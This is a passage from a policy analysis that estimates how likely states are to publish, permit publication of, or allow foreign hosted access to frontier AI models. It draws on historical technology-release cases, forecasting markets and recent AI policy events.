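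No government is known to have released a frontier AI model that it built or paid for. Falcon 40B came closest, but it led only among open models. CNAS judges that all the models in its index that countries trained from scratch are far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of those models have fewer than 70 billion parameters.

The monthly value of exclusivity, from the earlier rule for withholding a technology, was close to zero for all these models. When Motif 3 came out, a foreign army could already download about five better models. The releases show that governments will publish a model when secrecy would deny their rivals almost nothing, but not what a government would do with a model that nobody else could match.

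South Korea may provide a better test. Its government has budgeted 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) for a separate frontier model, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Most of the money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, compared with about 1,000 for each team in the current competition, and companies would have to match the state's investment. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) gives March 2027 as the starting date.

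Officials describe this project differently from the earlier ones. Ryu called the planned model a national security and strategic asset (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*). He also said that matching the richest American companies was unrealistic and that the aim was to come close to China's best models. On 23 October Deputy Prime Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that the model would have between two and about ten trillion parameters, and that the government had not yet decided how large a stake the public would own (Newspim). Neither man is reported to have said whether the weights would be public.

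If China's best models remain free to download, a Korean equivalent would have little exclusive value, and publishing it would be as easy a decision as publishing Motif 3. If more Chinese companies follow Alibaba in withholding their flagship models, the Korean model could be one of very few outside American and Chinese control. Its owners would then have more to lose by publishing it, but also more to gain, because foreign users would have fewer alternatives.

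## What rate of release the record gives, and how far it applies to AI

Governments have often released a technology when a rival had an equivalent, but rarely when no rival did. The table below lists 23 historical decisions. The state published the technology, or let its owner do so, in eight of the 11 decisions where a rival had an equivalent and in one of the 12 where no rival did. Some differences between AI and these technologies make release more likely and others make it less likely, so these rates are only a starting point for estimating the rate for AI.

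### Rules for counting

1. A case is one decision about one technology, or about a part that a state could release separately. A technology can appear twice if the state kept it at first and released it later.
2. A rival is an adversary or competitor, so an ally's equivalent does not count. Rivals count as having an equivalent if outsiders have published the technology or if it is obsolete.
3. The form of release is the widest access the state allowed: none, selective transfer, service only, or publication. Open sale of a product that buyers can copy counts as publication, because the state cannot take it back.
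4. Leaks and thefts do not count. Releases that the state could have stopped do.
5. Years run from the state's first possession or, where that date is unclear, from its first known rule on who could use the technology.

| Decision | Owner | Rival had an equivalent? | Form of release | Years until release | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: textile machinery, 1774 | Private | No | None | – | Protecting cloth makers |
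| Poland: Enigma methods, 1939 | State | No | Selective transfer | Under 10 | Threat of invasion |
| Britain: magnetron, 1940 | State | No | Selective transfer | Under 1 | Need for American factories |
| US: account of the bomb project, 1945 | State | No | Publication | Under 1 | Setting limits on what scientists could say |
| Britain: Enigma codebreaking, 1945 | State | No | None | – | Others still used similar machines |
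| US: bomb design, 1946 | State | No | None | – | Protecting the monopoly |
| Britain: jet engines for the Soviet Union, 1946 | Private | No | Selective transfer | Unclear | Money and trade |
| US: submarine tracking, 1960s | State | No | None | – | Soviet submarines could have become harder to find |
| Britain: public-key encryption, 1970 | State | No | None | – | Habit of secrecy in codes |
| US: differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | Private, with state advice | No | None | – | The attack worked on other ciphers |
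| US: F-22, 1997 | State | No | None | – | Fear of spreading the technology |
| US: GPS at full accuracy, 2000 | State | No | Service only | 19 | Civilian use, and a new way to block the signal locally |
| Britain: textile machinery, 1843 | Private | Yes | Publication | 69 | Smuggling and foreign makers |
| US: reactor research, 1955 | State | Yes | Publication | 9 | Reactor sales and influence |
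| Soviet Union: weapons help for China, 1957 | State | Yes | Selective transfer | 8 | Mao's political support |
| US: bomb designs for Britain, 1958 | State | Yes | Selective transfer | 13 | Joint work after Sputnik |
| US and Britain: fusion research, 1958 | State | Yes | Publication | Unclear | No lead left to protect |
| Britain: Enigma codebreaking, 1974 | State | Yes (obsolete) | Publication | 35 | Little left to protect |
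| US: differential cryptanalysis, early 1990s | Private, with state advice | Yes | Publication | 18 | Outsiders had published it |
| Britain: public-key encryption, 1997 | State | Yes | Publication | 27 | Secrecy brought no further benefit |
| US: strong encryption, 2000 | Private | Yes | Publication | 23 | Foreign supply and online commerce |
| US: Ghidra, 2019 | State | Yes | Publication | Unclear | Outside improvements and recruits |
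| US: F-22, after rivals built stealth fighters | State | Yes | None | – | Cost of making it safe to export |

Some of these codings are debatable. GPS counts as a case without an equivalent, although Russia had its own satellite navigation system in 2000. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a paper on national access to frontier AI, says Russia later had to revive that system.

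### The rates

| Reference class | Cases | Times it happened | Share | Laplace estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication while no rival had an equivalent | 12 | 1 | 8% | 14% |
| The same, codes only | 4 | 0 | 0% | 17% |
| Any outside access while no rival had an equivalent | 12 | 5 | 42% | 43% |
| Publication after a rival caught up | 11 | 8 | 73% | 69% |
| Selective transfer to allies, all decisions | 23 | 4 | 17% | 20% |

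The rate stays low if either of two cases is treated differently. The Smyth Report is the only case in the table of a state publishing a technology that no other state had, and it left out the hard parts of building a bomb. Excluding it makes the count zero out of 11. The table omits the DES cipher because it is unclear whether other states had a comparable one. Counting it as a second such publication would make the rate two in 13, or 15 per cent.

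The rate after a rival catches up depends more on which cases are counted. No nuclear state is known to have published a complete bomb design, but the table includes only the American and Soviet decisions. Adding one refusal for each of the other seven countries that acquired the bomb by 2000 lowers the rate from eight in 11 to eight in 18, or 44 per cent. Counting each of the 11,200 American patent secrecy orders of the Second World War as a case would raise it, because the government cancelled more than 90 per cent of them by the end of 1945.

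States were also slow to publish. In the six cases where a state published after a rival caught up and the timing is clear, the median wait was 25 years.

### What small samples can show

The last column uses a formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If a release happened k times in n cases, the estimated chance of a release in the next case is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula in effect adds one imaginary release and one imaginary refusal to the record. No releases in eight cases therefore gives an estimate of 1/10, or 10 per cent, rather than zero. Two releases in eight gives 3/10, or 30 per cent, so two decisions are enough to raise the estimate by 20 percentage points. With 80 cases and no releases, the estimate would be 1/82, or about 1 per cent, and two releases would raise it by only about 2 percentage points.

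A small record can also mislead by chance. If states released a certain kind of technology a quarter of the time, the probability of eight refusals in a row would still be 0.75⁸, or about 10 per cent. A record of no releases in eight cases therefore can't rule out a true rate of 25 per cent.

Laplace's rule corrects only for the small number of cases. It assumes that they are independent and that the next case will resemble them.

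### Why these cases are not a fair sample

The table omits secrets that governments still keep, so its release rates are probably too high, especially for technologies where rivals have caught up. For example, GCHQ's work on public-key encryption is in the table only because the agency eventually disclosed it.

Historians and journalists prefer dramatic cases, such as bombs and broken codes, which governments guarded unusually closely. A list of famous cases therefore probably makes governments look more secretive than they are with ordinary valuable technology. Such a list also leaves out technologies that no government tried to restrict, such as Linux, which became valuable worldwide without any state deciding whether to release it. Including these technologies would raise the release rate.

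The cases are also not independent of one another. The United States and Britain released their fusion research after a Soviet scientist had described his country's work, and two of the American decisions on encryption involved the same agency. The 11 cases in which a rival had caught up therefore provide less information than 11 unrelated cases would.

The United States or Britain made 21 of the 23 decisions, and China made none, so the count is a better guide to what the US government would do than to what China's would do.

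### What researchers have learned from analogies

Most researchers who compare AI with older technologies look for lessons and do not calculate rates. For *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) searched academic databases, the web and reference lists, and selected 43 English-language works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. Critics of the comparison object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, whereas AI has uses across the economy. Hatz replies that researchers can still use the comparison to find concepts, warn against policies that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

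That defence is convincing for designing policy, but less so for forecasting. Policymakers can learn from a failed policy even if AI is very different from nuclear weapons, but a base rate is informative only if the cases are similar in the ways that affect the decision to release. Hatz included only works about nuclear technology, so her selection also cannot show whether nuclear weapons are a better comparison for AI than encryption or GPS.

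The works she reviewed disagree about secrecy. Katja Grace studied Leo Szilard's attempt to stop physicists from publishing on fission and found that it had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord noted that Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and argued that even security as strict as Los Alamos's would leave rival AI teams close behind.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer 2024), a RAND report, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. One of its three themes is that governing physical assets differs from governing nonphysical ones, which suggests that encryption is the better precedent for model weights and nuclear material for chips.

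Woodward and Rogoyski chose encryption, GPS and Cold War export controls as precedents. They conclude from encryption that controls on easily copied software tend to fail, and from GPS that states build alternatives to a service that another state can switch off. They also argue that the encryption case illustrates how experts who move abroad take their knowledge with them. These mechanisms are plausible, but three chosen precedents cannot show how often they operate.

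### What differs with AI

Copying a model costs almost nothing, and the copy works immediately. This should make a government less willing to publish its own best model. It also makes a private owner's publication harder to reverse, though it may still be possible to restrict. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that American law could reach the websites that distribute weights and the cloud companies that run them. He admits it could not easily reach companies and computers abroad, which matter most for keeping a model from a rival state.

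Private ownership raises the rate of permitted release, because a company can publish unless an official stops it. But companies rarely want to publish their best models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) observed that OpenAI and Meta were both moving towards keeping their frontier models closed and releasing only less advanced ones openly. The article opposes this trend, so the observation is unlikely to be wishful thinking.

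A Chinese developer has now written a similar distinction into its own rules. According to Inc. Russia, a business news site, DeepSeek published a policy in December 2026 that assesses each model's abilities in four areas of risk, including cyberattacks and biological weapons:

- If the model is weaker than the best open models, DeepSeek can publish it after routine checks.
- If it matches or beats the best open models but trails the best closed ones, publication needs a further risk assessment and the approval of an ethics committee.
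- If it matches the best closed models in even one area, DeepSeek must show that it has an adequate margin of safety before publishing.

DeepSeek has not said that it will withhold any particular model, and it would decide separately whether to sell hosted access.

Companies can also remove a dangerous skill from a model before publishing it. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A government worried mainly about hacking might allow such a release even if it would have stopped the full version. Britain did not have this option with jet engines, because it had no way to sell one that customers could fly but not use in a fighter.

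Because hosted access lets companies earn money abroad without giving the model away, it lowers the rate of publication and raises the rate at which governments let foreigners use their best technology. GPS is the only case in the table with this option, and the United States took it. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that promises of continued access are even less credible for AI, because the firms that own the models have obligations to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

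### Who gains when a model becomes public

Small groups could misuse AI in ways that they could not misuse a stolen jet engine. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It starts from the point that withholding an AI model delays only people who cannot get something equivalent elsewhere. Publication therefore adds this much to a group's expected capability after t years:

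added capability = q × e^(−λt)

where q is the usefulness of the model to the group, λ is the yearly rate at which such groups find a substitute, and e is about 2.718. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, then after one year publication adds 39 per cent of its usefulness to the adversaries, because many of them would have found a substitute anyway, and 50 per cent to the defenders. A small criminal group that has no other source gains nearly 100 per cent.

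Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Publication with safeguards | 44% |
| Early access for defenders, then publication with safeguards | 31% |
| Permanent controlled access | 18% |
| Publication with few restrictions | 7% |

Permanent control was best in under 3 per cent of the quarter of combinations that assumed the least misuse by small groups, but in 38 per cent of the quarter that assumed the most. These shares are not probabilities. The share for permanent control rose to 32 per cent when Commey widened the range of assumptions and fell to 8 per cent when he narrowed it. His model also ranks policies by their benefit to society, whereas a government may care more about its military lead. His model still supports the conclusion that fear of misuse by small groups lowers the rate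 of publication, especially for a leading AI model, which has no substitutes.

The need for computing power makes release more likely, because it keeps most small groups from running the largest models. The effect is probably modest, because the main rival states have the chips to run them.

Short leads raise the rate of publication the most. Historical technologies often took years to move from the first group in the table, where publication was rare, to the second, where it was common. A leading AI model that its owner has released may make that move in four to eight months. However, governments do not always publish as soon as a rival catches up, as the median wait of 25 years shows. Companies decide faster, which is another reason to expect a higher rate of publication for private models than for state ones.

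The state-backed AI models already built fit the second group. Their developers had published the weights of 74 per cent of them by January 2026, close to the historical release rate of 73 per cent. The match is partly coincidence, because many of those projects only adapted a model that was already public.

### Published forecasts

No published forecast found so far covers all four outcomes, and the closest ones are about restrictions. *Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?*, a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, combined volunteers' predictions into an 89 per cent chance that the United States would deny trained models to some foreign entities, a 10 per cent chance that it would deny them to 100 or more countries, and a 3 per cent chance that it would stop all transfers. The page showed only 13 forecasters.

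In a companion Metaculus question, *Will the US restrict use of generative AI via API before 2026?*, 19 forecasters gave a 35 per cent chance of restrictions on some entities and a 7 per cent chance of a ban on all foreign users with licences for exceptions. The Commerce Department imposed something close to such a ban for two Anthropic models in June 2026, after the question's deadline, so the forecast was not wrong. However, the forecasters had thought limits on weights much more likely than limits on hosted access, and the government restricted hosted access and never enforced its rule on weights.

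The answer to a forecasting question can depend on its exact wording. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) asked about new controls on frontier AI by 31 July 2026, but counted only controls that applied broadly. The June order cut off foreign users worldwide, but it applied to only one company's models, so on a strict reading it would not count.

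Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has more recent questions. In *Will a government mandate restrict access to an OpenAI or xAI model*, a handful of traders put the chance of a legal restriction before 2027 at 40 per cent. In *Will OpenAI delay OR withdraw a model release*, traders put the chance that US government demands would cause a delay or withdrawal by the end of 2026 at 20 per cent. OpenAI did limit the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so the answer to the second question may depend on whether a request counts as a demand. With so few traders on either question, one person can change these odds a lot.

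On another question, Manifold traders gave a 15 per cent chance that a company would publish a frontier model to please the US administration. State of AI, which made the original prediction, says that OpenAI's gpt-oss does not qualify because it came earlier and was a tier below the frontier. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes a less formal prediction. Since January 2025, observers have expected Beijing to force its developers to close their models, but the open releases have continued.

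### Four outcomes, four estimates

The estimates below are judgements based on the historical rates, adjusted for the differences described above. They apply to decisions made before the end of 2028. The second, third and fourth rows cover cases where the owner wants to release the model. A model is leading if no rival state is known to match it, and trailing if a rival already matches or beats it.

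| Outcome | Nearest historical record | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state publishes its own leading model | 1 of 12 | 3% | 1–10% |
| A state permits publication of a leading private model | 0 of 3 privately owned technologies | 35% | 15–60% |
| A state permits publication of a trailing private model | 3 of 3 privately owned technologies | 90% | 80–97% |
| A state permits foreign hosted access to a leading private model | 1 of 1 (GPS) | 85% | 65–95% |

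The first estimate is below the historical rate because the only past example did not give away a usable weapon. A state with a leading model could also gain many of the benefits of publication by selling hosted access or waiting a few months. The most likely exception would be a scientific model with little military use.

The second estimate is the least certain. The American government supports open models and exempts them from its testing programme, and China's draft rules would grant automatic licences. But officials in Washington cut off hosted access to Fable 5 within days because of its hacking skills, and China proposes to ban exports of AI that writes malicious code. The chance is probably nearer 15 per cent for a model as good at hacking as Mythos, and it may be above half for one without such skills.

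Few owners of leading models will ask to publish them, so far fewer than 35 per cent of leading models should become public. If the owners of one leading model in ten wanted to publish, and governments allowed 35 per cent of those releases, about 3.5 per cent of leading models would become public.

The third estimate is higher than the general historical rate of 73 per cent because it covers only private models. Neither the United States nor China is known to have blocked the publication of a private model, even while officials were discussing restrictions. A serious attack using an open model could quickly change that. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* considers human misuse a more troubling danger of open models than an AI takeover, partly because closed models are about six months ahead and could help people prepare for a takeover.

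For the fourth outcome, permission means that ordinary customers in allied countries can use the model within six months of its launch at home. Fable 5 met that standard, because the American restriction on it lasted less than three weeks. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions weeks after the order ended, so the chance of permission is closer to even for models with the strongest hacking skills. Governments also have a reason to restore access quickly, because the threat of losing it can lead other countries to build alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of the European, Russian and Chinese alternatives to GPS at tens of billions of dollars, which those governments paid partly because the United States could switch GPS off.
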